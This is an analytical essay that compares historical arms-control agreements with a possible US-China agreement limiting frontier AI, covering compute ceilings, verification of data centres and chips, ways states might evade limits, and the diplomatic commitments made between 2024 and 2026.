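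Britain had already proposed a treaty to ban biological weapons everywhere, and Nixon endorsed its aims. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014) describes how American and Soviet negotiators removed two of the treaty's main provisions, on-site inspection and a ban on research. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. A few months earlier, the Soviet leadership had secretly approved a large expansion of its own programme, which grew to 40 to 50 facilities. Some stood ready to make thousands of tons of biological weapons within a year of an order to prepare for war.

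Western governments got firm evidence only when the director of a Soviet laboratory defected in October 1989. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, knew about it but denied it. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted it in 1992 and promised inspections of the military laboratories, but Russian negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996. Three of those laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

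The Soviet leaders may have believed that the Americans were cheating too. After Nixon's announcement, the FBI and the US Army went on telling Moscow, through a double agent, that a secret American programme continued. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises a book by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, and suggests that the deception may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief. In his testimony, Leitenberg concluded that the deception did not affect the decision to break the treaty. He relied on interviews with Soviet officials and on party documents that never mention the deception. But the documents date from 1986 onwards, so they are weak evidence of what Soviet leaders thought in 1971.

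The cheating did the United States little military harm, because it could still retaliate with nuclear weapons and the Soviet systems could not reach its mainland outside Alaska. Western Europe and China were more exposed. Nixon's decision still looks prudent for his own country, but Moscow did not follow the American example.

### Incidents at sea, 1972

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, sometimes cutting across each other's bows, and each side's aircraft flew low over the other's ships. An American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in May 1967. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea near an American carrier. Each navy had reason to fear that a captain's bravado would kill sailors and start a crisis that neither government wanted.

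The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 regulated how the American and Soviet navies behaved but did not limit what they built. Ships shadowing the other side had to stay far enough away to avoid a collision. The Soviet negotiators wanted a fixed minimum distance, but the Americans refused. Crews had to signal their intentions and were not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships. The agreement barely covered submerged submarines, which are useful because they stay hidden.

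Verification was easy because crews could see near-collisions themselves, without satellites. Naval officers met every year to review complaints, mostly in private. Dangerous encounters became less common, although Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea in 1988, in a dispute over territorial waters. The arrangement survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the end of détente, probably in part because it required very little of either navy.

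### The nuclear cuts of 1991

In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow failed to overthrow Gorbachev. The Soviet Union was breaking up, with thousands of short-range nuclear warheads spread across several of its republics. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range land-based missiles. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. Bush asked Moscow to do the same but did not wait for an answer. Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later, and Yeltsin extended them in January 1992.

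The cuts were fast because the two governments made them without a treaty or inspections. A negotiated agreement would have taken years, and the Soviet Union had only three months left. By the middle of 1992, Russia had collected the short-range warheads from the other former republics.

The lack of inspections also means that nobody outside Russia knows how fully it kept its promises. American officials have said it did not keep them completely, and outsiders still estimate that it has one or two thousand short-range warheads. The method suited weapons that the United States no longer wanted and that Moscow feared losing control of. It would have been much riskier with weapons that either side still relied on.

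### Why arms control is so rare

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states avoid arms control partly because inspectors who can find a hidden weapon can also learn where to bomb, which units are weak and whom to bribe. The paper considers the usual explanation, that states fear secret cheating, incomplete because a state could always prove its honesty by letting inspectors go everywhere, and inspectors cost far less than armies. An agreement therefore needs monitoring that reveals enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the other side would do better by using the information to attack or to build up its own forces.

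Suppose, for example, that a state values keeping an agreement 40 points more than being caught breaking it, and values having a new weapon 100 points more than being caught. Trying to build the weapon in secret lowers the state's payoff by 2 points a year and has a 20% chance of success each year.

- The expected gain from a year of cheating is 0.2 × 100 − 2 = 18.
- The state loses the 40 if it succeeds, because the agreement then ends, or if monitors catch it first. If *t* is their chance of catching an effort that has not yet succeeded, the expected loss is 40 × (0.2 + 0.8*t*).
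- The loss is at least as large as the gain when *t* is about 31% or more.

If the effort has a 40% chance of success each year, the expected gain rises to 38, and *t* must be about 92%. Suppose that any monitoring with more than a 60% chance of catching a cheat would also expose the state to attack. Then the two sides can agree to limit the slower weapon but not the faster one.

Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three periods that include almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship, which took years and usually happened in the open. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and conscription let armies grow quickly, so limits on air and land forces would have required inspections. Britain resisted these, partly because they would have revealed its low stocks,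 the "bareness of the cupboard", to France, which depended on British help. The same powers therefore limited their battleships but not their armies or air forces.

In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to ban intermediate-range missiles, which were on mobile launchers that satellites could easily miss. Washington first demanded inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised it could not tolerate Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive plants. The 1987 treaty provided for narrower inspections. At one Soviet factory, for example, a sensor checked whether missiles coming out were of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

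Coe and Vaynman's most contentious example is Iraq. They argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors in the 1990s because the office that had hidden his weapons programmes also protected his life, and because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. By 1996 he had no forbidden weapons left. They conclude that if inspections had not endangered him, Iraq would have opened up and avoided the 2003 war. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, since Washington also wanted to remove him.

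The theory has two relevant gaps. It assumes that both sides know what a war or an arms race would bring them, but rivals often disagree about who would win. It also leaves out states that would not arm even without an agreement, so it does not account for the 1991 cuts, which could happen without monitoring because each government had its own reasons to make them. The biological convention fits the theory better, since neither spies nor inspectors could check compliance and the Soviet Union broke it.

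### When civilian and military uses look alike

To judge whether states can limit a technology, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe look at two of its properties. They don't rely on the label "dual-use", because nearly every weapon has some civilian counterpart. The first property is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, which determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. The second is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which matters because inspectors of something used everywhere will also learn about much else. Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 military technologies by these properties and compared the attempts to control them.

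| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles after 1970: few obstacles to limits | Warships: limits that rely on spies and satellites or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear material: intrusive inspections that states can tolerate | Cyber weapons, drones, anti-satellite weapons: almost no limits |

Nuclear inspections are a useful example because the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets. But the military risk was small, because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about tanks or aircraft. West Germany also gained from showing Moscow that it was not building a bomb.

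Anti-satellite weapons had neither advantage. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted to include the American Space Shuttle in a ban, and the Americans could not find an acceptable way to prove it was harmless. By the 1980s many branches of the armed forces and the economy also relied on satellites, so close inspection would have revealed too much. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

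A proposed missile freeze failed in 1964, but the superpowers limited missile launchers in the SALT agreement of 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe partly disagree, pointing out that the missiles had changed as well. Early military and space rockets stood on similar launch pads, but by the late 1960s military missiles were in underground silos that looked nothing like a space centre. Both changes were probably necessary, because satellites still had to be able to detect the silos.

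Their scheme sorts technologies into only two levels on each property, and they did the sorting knowing how the negotiations had ended. It still explains more than the label "dual-use" does. For the hardest group, in which they expect AI to fall, they suggest limiting behaviour instead of possession. The Incidents at Sea Agreement did this, but states can detect a violation of such a limit only after it happens.

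### Six candidate conditions

The cases suggest six conditions that make restraint between rivals more likely:

- Both leaderships believe in a shared danger. In 1922 it was a ruinous naval race, and in 1991 the loss of control over warheads. Soviet leaders in 1971 evidently did not see their own germ weapons in this way.
- Negotiators can define and count what they are limiting. Tonnage and silos are easy to count, but the biological convention depends largely on the purpose for which someone grows a microbe.
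- Each side can check the other without exposing itself to attack.
- The rivals are roughly equal, or a trade makes up for the difference, as Article XIX did for Japan.
- The agreement has enough support at home, including in the armed forces. Coe and Vaynman treat domestic opposition mostly as a result of weak monitoring, which leaves hawks unconvinced. That does not explain the Japanese officers, who objected to the ratio itself.
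- The rivals have some political understanding about the disputes that made them arm.

Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, would treat the last condition as the most important and say that it cannot be met. He argues that meaningful limits are impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing order while its adversaries want to overturn it. This is too sweeping, since Japan and the Soviet Union both accepted real limits while hoping to change the order. But Japan abandoned those limits after it invaded Manchuria, which supports a weaker version of his claim.

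The table applies the conditions to the five cases and to the two main agreements of 1972. The entries are rough judgements.

| Case | Shared danger | Countable object | Tolerable checks | Parity or trade | Support at home | Political understanding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Partly | Partly | No | No | Untested | No | No agreement |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by trade | At first | Until 1931 | Battleships limited until 1936 |
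| Biological convention, 1972 | No | No | No | On paper | Not in the Soviet military | Partly | Soviet Union cheated from the start |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Yes | Yes, as conduct | Yes | Same rules for both | Yes | Yes, then no | Fewer dangerous encounters |
| Nuclear cuts, 1991 | Yes | Partly | No | Matched steps | Yes | Yes | Large cuts, extent unknown |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lasted 30 years |
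| SALT launcher freeze, 1972 | Partly | Launchers only | Yes | Yes, by trade | Contested | Yes | Launchers limited, warheads multiplied |

Checking compliance seems to matter most when an agreement requires a state to give up something it still wants. The naval treaty, the ABM Treaty and the launcher freeze all required this, and each allowed the parties to watch one another. The biological convention required it without any checks and failed. Political understanding looks less essential for modest rules of conduct, since the Incidents at Sea Agreement outlived détente. Even the successful limits moved competition to whatever the negotiators had not counted, from battleships to carriers and from launchers to warheads.

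Seven cases cannot establish much about six conditions, which could combine in 64 ways even if each were only present or absent. The cases are also not independent, since four of the agreements date from the same seven weeks in the spring of 1972 and the United States took part in all seven. They are famous cases, and people remember treaties better than failed talks. Adding the failed negotiations on armies, air forces and anti-satellite weapons would make the record look much worse. Anyone who fills in such a table also already knows the results, which makes it tempting to mark a condition as absent wherever restraint failed.

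It is also unclear how much the limits caused restraint and how much they recorded decisions governments had already made. The United States had little use for germ weapons in 1969 and was building no new missile launchers in 1972. If Cameron is right that the superpowers used arms control to protect their joint dominance, that shared interest predated the treaties and might have restrained them anyway. The naval treaty is stronger evidence that limits caused restraint, because its members scrapped ships they had already begun to build, though tight budgets might have stopped some of those ships too. The renewed naval race after 1936 does not settle whether the treaty had caused the earlier restraint, because Japan had already chosen expansion before it left.

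The best evidence comes from comparing different weapons from the same period, because the general political mood cannot explain why governments limited one and not another. Between the wars, the same governments, with the same quarrels and budgets, limited battleships but failed to limit aircraft. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers but not warheads. Much of the difference is that limits on battleships and launchers were easier to check, although in 1972 the United States also wanted to keep its lead in missiles with multiple warheads.

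## Whether those conditions hold for frontier AI

The naval powers could limit battleships in 1922 because they agreed on what a battleship was and could count them. Nothing in frontier AI is as easy to define and count. An agreement might limit the computing used to train a model, what the finished model can do, the use of AI to do AI research, the publication of models, or how armies use them. Whether the other conditions hold depends a good deal on which of these the two governments choose to limit.

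### What an agreement could limit

Training compute is the nearest equivalent to tonnage. Engineers measure it in operations, the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs, so a ceiling can be a single number. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling frontier AI, four of which set such a ceiling. The ceilings range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations per training run, a thousandfold difference, so there is evidently no agreement on where the danger starts. The European Union's AI Act, which regulates large models without banning them, sets its threshold at 10²⁵.

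A ceiling on training also leaves out *inference*, the running of a finished model. Many models solve harder problems if they run longer, so a developer could partly make up for a smaller training run with more inference. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), all existing compute thresholds apply to training, not inference.

Dangerous capabilities are closer to what governments worry about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that developers must test each frontier model for how much it would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, and must hold it back while the risk is unmanageable. But such capabilities are hard to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts AI with the 1987 missile treaty, under which inspectors measured neutrons from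 the warheads to tell a banned missile from a permitted one. Any trained expert could repeat that measurement, but no instrument gives a comparable reading of what an AI model will do. A developer could also keep its best model away from the tests.

Automated AI research may be the most important thing to limit. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can do enough AI research to produce a dangerous successor, even if it could not do much harm itself. But this kind of work is very hard to define, because the same coding agent can repair a company's website and speed up its next training run. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, so counting chips would not help much, and inspectors would have to read what the model was working on.

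The release of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is easy to define. Anyone can see a public release that violates an agreement, but nobody can reverse it. The weights of the best open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and Barnett says that proving every copy is gone is an unsolved problem. Outsiders might never notice a theft or a secret transfer.

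Some military uses are also simple to define, such as letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. Limits on such uses resemble the Incidents at Sea Agreement, except that ships' crews could see a near-collision and outsiders cannot see the software in a command post. In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe suggest deliberately making military AI recognisable, by running it on separate networks and distinct hardware or by giving it technical marks that civilian models lack. They think the leading powers have a common interest in this, but an army that hopes to pass off its attack drones as delivery drones does not want them to be recognisable.

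Training compute and public release are the only things negotiators could both define and observe. Training compute matters more to the rivalry because the most capable American models are already closed. Most research on verification concerns training compute.

### How inspectors could check a ceiling on training

Baker and colleagues divide the problem in two. A country has to show that the computing it declares follows the rules, and that it has no large amount of computing it has not declared. The work would go roughly as follows:

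1. Each country declares its AI chips and the data centres that hold them.
2. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible because so few firms are involved. TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory that they need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.
3. Each government looks for undeclared sites, using satellites, electricity records, sales records, spies and informers.
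4. Inspectors check what the declared chips are doing.
5. If they cannot be sure, the operator switches the chips off. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would then have inspectors keep checking that the chips stay off.

Checking what the chips are doing is the most technical part. Devices on the network cables could record the data passing between chips, and meters could record the chips' power use. The developer would hand over a log of the training run. Inspectors would repeat randomly chosen pieces of the run on a small cluster of chips that both sides trusted, to see whether they got the same results. They would also compare the total computing in the log with the power readings, to check that no large block was missing from the log.

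How easily a hidden site can be found depends mostly on its size. A data centre with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs a cooling plant that looks out of place on a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a satellite image classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. With 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket. With 100, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container. These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to conceal.

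Sales records help account for most of the world's frontier AI chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

How much a hidden site matters depends on the ceiling. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job gets about 40% of that. So 10,000 chips perform 4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second and reach 10²⁵ operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about a month. The same arithmetic gives the other entries in the table.

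| Chips at the hidden site | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

At a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, a country could cheat within a useful time only by using a very large hidden site, the kind that satellites and spies are most likely to find. At 10²⁴, it could break the agreement in a month using a site that looks like a supermarket. The draft treaty with the lower ceiling would therefore require monitoring of every cluster larger than 16 H100s, a threshold far below what any satellite could spot. Negotiators would have to choose between a high ceiling that they could check fairly well and a low one that would keep models much weaker but be harder to check.

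### What the inspectors would learn

Coe and Vaynman's explanation of why arms control is rare applies here, because an inspector who can see what a data centre is doing may also be able to steal from it. Baker and colleagues list model weights, algorithms, training data and users' private data among the things at risk. An inspector would also learn where the power and cooling systems were, which could help a saboteur.

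Vaynman and Volpe conclude that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control, where any check good enough to catch cheating would reveal too much. They therefore reject the popular idea of copying the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Their argument is stronger against rules about what models can do than against a ceiling on training. Companies often announce the size of their own data centres, so counting the chips in commercial sites would reveal little that is secret. Baker and colleagues also hope to automate the more sensitive checks, so that inspectors would learn only whether a training run had followed the rules. But they admit that much of the equipment for this does not yet exist or has not been seriously tested, and that a determined state could probably evade it until much more research is done. Whistleblower schemes and staff interviews could start sooner. They would work better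 in a country where unhappy engineers can safely talk, so Washington has reason to doubt how well they would work in China.

Military data centres would be the hardest to inspect. Barnett expects that governments may refuse to open them, but points out that the United States and the Soviet Union eventually accepted intrusive inspection of nuclear sites under the START treaties, despite deep distrust. Their agreements of the 1970s had not involved inspectors. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers an inspection agency made up of American allies more likely than one that includes China, partly because Washington would fear Chinese espionage. An agency of allies might develop useful methods, but it could not verify an agreement with China.

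### How a country could get round the ceiling

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today, 1,000 would be enough in about four years at the slow rate, or in a little over a year at the fast rate. At the fast rate, a compute limit that inspectors could enforce when the governments signed the agreement might no longer prevent dangerous training a year or two later.

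The outlook may be better than this suggests. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that the compute needed for modest abilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over the period it studied, but that progress at the frontier came mainly from using more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that many efficiency gains appear only in very large training runs, so a ceiling on compute might slow the gains that would otherwise weaken it. If both papers are right, a ceiling would slow the most advanced models considerably but do much less to stop last year's abilities from spreading. Barnett thinks that restraint lasting more than a few months would also require limits on research, with officials tracking and interviewing the relatively few people able to advance the frontier. This monitoring would be intrusive, and it would become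 pointless once AI systems could do the research themselves.

A developer could also spread a training run across many sites. The chips in a run constantly exchange results, so companies have usually put them all in one building, which makes them easy to find. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes newer methods that need far less communication. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research in which large-scale training needed only about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips. It warns that a developer could divide a run among several cloud providers to keep each part below the reporting threshold. It also says that if these methods keep improving, frontier training could become physically undetectable within a decade.

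Some scattered training would not be hard to see. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but those sites would average more than 800 megawatts each. Microsoft and Google are already building linked data centres on roughly this scale, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). A hundred sites of 1,000 chips each would be much harder for inspectors to find, though the cheat would still need 100,000 unrecorded chips. Tracking chips from the factory is the best defence against scattering because it works equally well however small the sites are, but it does nothing about chips already sold or smuggled.

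Finally, a government could build in secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars on evading an agreement. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines a sunken data centre with 100,000 chips. Power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would not. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 chips, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, and common faults need a technician to unplug a part and clean it. A rich state could install many spares, but it would also need pressure hulls from well-known shipyards and ships able to lay power cables, of which there are perhaps 20 to 30 in the world. Teague and colleagues think a state that cheated would more likely build underground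 or in a building disguised as a factory, which the difficulties of building underwater do not rule out.

### Would China negotiate from behind?

Ferguson argues that China should want an agreement now because it is behind. China Books Review's *Before parity*, written shortly before the presidents' summit of May 2026, draws the opposite lesson from the Cold War. It compares China to the Soviet Union and predicts that credible talks on controlling AI will not be possible until Beijing has comparable capabilities.

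The Soviet record mostly supports the second view. Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan, which, on one reading that Hatz reports, it saw as an attempt to cement American dominance. It also showed little interest in missile talks until it had nearly caught up. But it signed the test ban in 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 while it was still far behind, and neither treaty stopped it from building more weapons. The Soviet government seems to have objected less to negotiating from behind than to signing agreements that would keep it behind. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible once each superpower could devastate the other, which requires less than parity.

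If China reasons in the same way, the form of the limit will matter a great deal. A freeze on each country's stock of chips would preserve an American advantage of roughly seven to one in the computing power delivered since 2022. Because progress at the frontier depends mainly on compute, China would be agreeing to permanent second place, and it is hard to see why any Chinese leader would do so. An equal ceiling on each training run would be easier for China to accept, because one run uses only part of a country's chips and China could probably reach the ceiling too, if somewhat later. The United States would lose its lead in the size of its training runs but keep its advantage in running models for many more users. This would be a trade like those of 1922 and 1972, in which one side accepted a lower number in return for something else.

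Washington might well refuse a ceiling that lets China catch up. Such a ceiling is incompatible with Anthropic's plan to lock in an American lead. *Before parity* suggests a smaller trade. Selected Chinese firms would get tightly controlled access to Mythos to check their own software for flaws, with Anthropic's engineers running the tests. In return, China would show restraint of its own. This trade might ease Chinese fears, but it would leave the American lead intact.

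Waiting for parity is also dangerous. Stafford and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, modelled technology races and found that those between closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. Verification will also become harder as chips spread and training becomes more efficient, and Barnett doubts that anyone will recognise the point of no return before passing it. By the time China is willing to sign an agreement, inspectors may no longer be able to verify compliance. Ferguson is probably wrong to think that being behind will make China negotiate, but he makes a good case that both countries would be better off if it did.

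### Companies and the civilian benefits

Unlike SALT's limits on missiles, a ceiling on frontier AI would deprive civilians of useful technology, because the models that alarm generals also write software and help with medical research. Drawing on his experience as President Biden's national security adviser, Sullivan (2026) observes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the line between nuclear power and nuclear weapons is fairly clear, but that one AI model can serve both science and war.

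Barnett's version of a ceiling would let people keep using existing models, so the public would lose only future improvements. Investors would lose more. Ferguson cites forecasts that a few large companies will spend between $4 trillion and $9 trillion over five years, much of it on data centres. At the top of that range, a 10% return would require $900 billion in annual profit. Companies have made these plans on the assumption that models will keep improving, so a ceiling becomes more expensive as they spend more.

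Some of them are already fighting much milder rules. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had raised more than $125 million in the year before Ferguson wrote. It argues that AI rules would help China. The US government is also a long way from imposing a ceiling. In May 2026 President Trump postponed an order creating a voluntary review of new models, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead. The weaker version he signed in June asks some companies to submit powerful models 30 days before release.

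American voters are more favourable. Ferguson reports a poll in which 76% thought AI needed regulation and almost 80% of Trump voters wanted more of it. But voters who want regulation may not want an agreement with China, and support might fall if opponents presented a ceiling as a gift to Beijing.

Companies need not be an obstacle. Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading governments and firms that would set common standards for separating military from civilian AI. Firms might join because governments would pay more for approved systems, because outsiders would lose access to valuable markets, or because states would help with the costs. These are plausible reasons to accept a standard, but weaker reasons to accept a ceiling, which would stop a firm from improving its main product. But a ceiling that also bound competitors would at least spare a cautious company from choosing between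 safety and market share.

Much less is known about how Chinese companies would react. Beijing could more easily order them to comply, and *Before parity* considers Beijing more likely than Washington to nationalise its AI developers. Nationalisation would simplify enforcement inside China but make it harder for outsiders to see what was happening.

### How quickly capabilities spread

The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force about 25 years after the first atomic bomb, and only five countries had tested one by then. Governments will have less time to agree on restraint in AI if rivals match Mythos as soon as Anthropic expected. McNamara (2024) points out in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* that nuclear weapons are difficult to copy well, whereas many AI systems are easy to copy once somebody has paid for the original research.

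Secrecy would not add much time. Hatz describes a study of the Manhattan Project by the philosopher Toby Ord, who found that Soviet spies got past even that project's security. Ord concluded that the main ideas behind a powerful AI system would also leak and that rival teams would stay close behind.

An agreement between the United States and China could therefore slow the frontier without stopping other countries from reaching it. A five-year ceiling, for example, might give developers elsewhere time to catch up. Barnett expects each power to bring in its own allies, which is plausible while the two countries lead by so much and so few companies can make advanced chips. He worries that this will change as more countries acquire data centres and fewer align with either power. The shared wish to keep dangerous models from everybody else might also bring the rivals together, as a similar wish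 about nuclear weapons did for the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1960s, although model files are much harder to monitor than uranium enrichment plants.

### Different fears, and Taiwan

Both governments can name the same dangers. Sullivan lists terrorists with AI-designed weapons, military systems that start a conflict by accident and, in the longer term, a powerful system pursuing aims its makers never intended. But each government seems to fear the other country more than any of these, judging by warnings from the American treasury secretary and China's security minister. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt a broad agreement is likely until the major powers share an idea of what stability in AI would mean.

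Experts also disagree about how soon the danger will arrive. Sullivan notes that some expect AI to spread over decades, like other technologies, while others expect superintelligence within a few years. In 1972, by contrast, no one disputed that hydrogen bombs worked.

Beijing may have a further reason for caution that Washington does not share. *Before parity* suggests that Chinese leaders may doubt whether a model as capable as Mythos would keep to the Communist Party's line. They might then prefer weaker AI built into factories and military equipment. Their fear of losing control of a model would be partly a fear of losing control of what people read, but it could still support mutual restraint. The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years even though the officials who supported it wanted quite different things from it. A narrow agreement probably needs only overlapping fears, but a ceiling that held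 back a technology both countries prize would need stronger ones.

Even if both governments had the right fears, they would still lack an understanding on Taiwan, which creates a special problem for verification. The most promising way to enforce a ceiling is to track new chips from the factory, and TSMC's most advanced factories are in Taiwan, which Beijing claims. Inspections there would raise the question of whose permission was needed. A war over Taiwan would end the talks and might destroy the factories.

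### A verdict on each condition

Of the earlier cases, the conditions for frontier AI in late 2026 most resemble those of the Baruch Plan, a discouraging precedent. Verification is somewhat easier now because there are satellites and few factories make the chips. The assessments below are for a cap on large training runs. Rules of conduct, such as a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, would require each side to give up less and depend less on parity, but would be harder to verify.

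| Condition | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shared danger | Partly met | Both governments recognise misuse and loss of control, but each fears the other more |
| Countable object | Partly met | Training compute is countable, but a fixed ceiling covers less of the danger each year |
| Tolerable checks | Partly met | Governments can find most very large sites, but cannot yet check their use without exposing secrets |
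| Parity or a trade | Unmet | The United States wants to keep its lead, and China is unlikely to accept a limit that preserves it |
| Support at home | Partly met | American voters favour regulation, but the White House and some companies resist it, and Chinese opinion is hard to judge |
| Political understanding | Unmet | Taiwan is unresolved, and both countries still use trade in chips and minerals as a weapon |

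## What Washington and Beijing have agreed and what has been proposed

Between November 2024 and November 2026, the United States and China agreed on a sentence about nuclear weapons, a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but they have not begun to negotiate a ceiling on frontier AI. The two governments rarely publish a joint text after a summit. Each issues its own summary, or *readout*, so a promise in both readouts is much better evidence of a commitment than one an official mentions on television.

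### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. According to Brookings, the delegations were badly matched because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests this happened because Beijing saw the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, whereas Washington wanted a specialised discussion of risks.

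In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes this wording from the American readout. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the September 2026 talks, calls the Lima affirmation the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

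The Lima statement is a form of mutual restraint, but both governments gave up little by making it. Neither had shown any wish to let a machine launch its missiles, and neither can inspect the other's command system. The statement also doesn't stop either government from using AI to detect an attack and recommend a response, so a president could be formally in control but have only minutes to disagree. The Geneva talks lapsed after President Trump took office.

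### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists purchases of Boeing aircraft and farm products, and Chinese promises on rare earths, but does not mention AI. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* reports that neither side's readout explicitly mentioned technology competition.

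A few days later, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026), an article in China Daily, reported that the presidents had agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, citing a Foreign Ministry briefing of 19 May. The agreement was evidently real, since talks followed in September, but in May the White House did not list it among the summit's achievements.

### Washington, September 2026

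Shortly before Xi's state visit in September, Treasury Secretary Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. American officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. After the visit, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a nearly identical commitment from the White House. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

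These are the firmest commitments so far, though they lack detail. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American fact sheet does not define an incident. The White House announced that both leaders would now call the technology "super intelligence", because Trump thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake, but the Chinese list still uses the term AI.

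The leaders' remarks went further than the written commitments. Xi urged the two countries to build on their strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, according to People's Daily Online's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, told reporters the presidents had also agreed to work together to prevent the misuse of AI. The White House passage on AI quoted by The Korea Times covers the dialogue and the incident channel, but not a joint effort against misuse.

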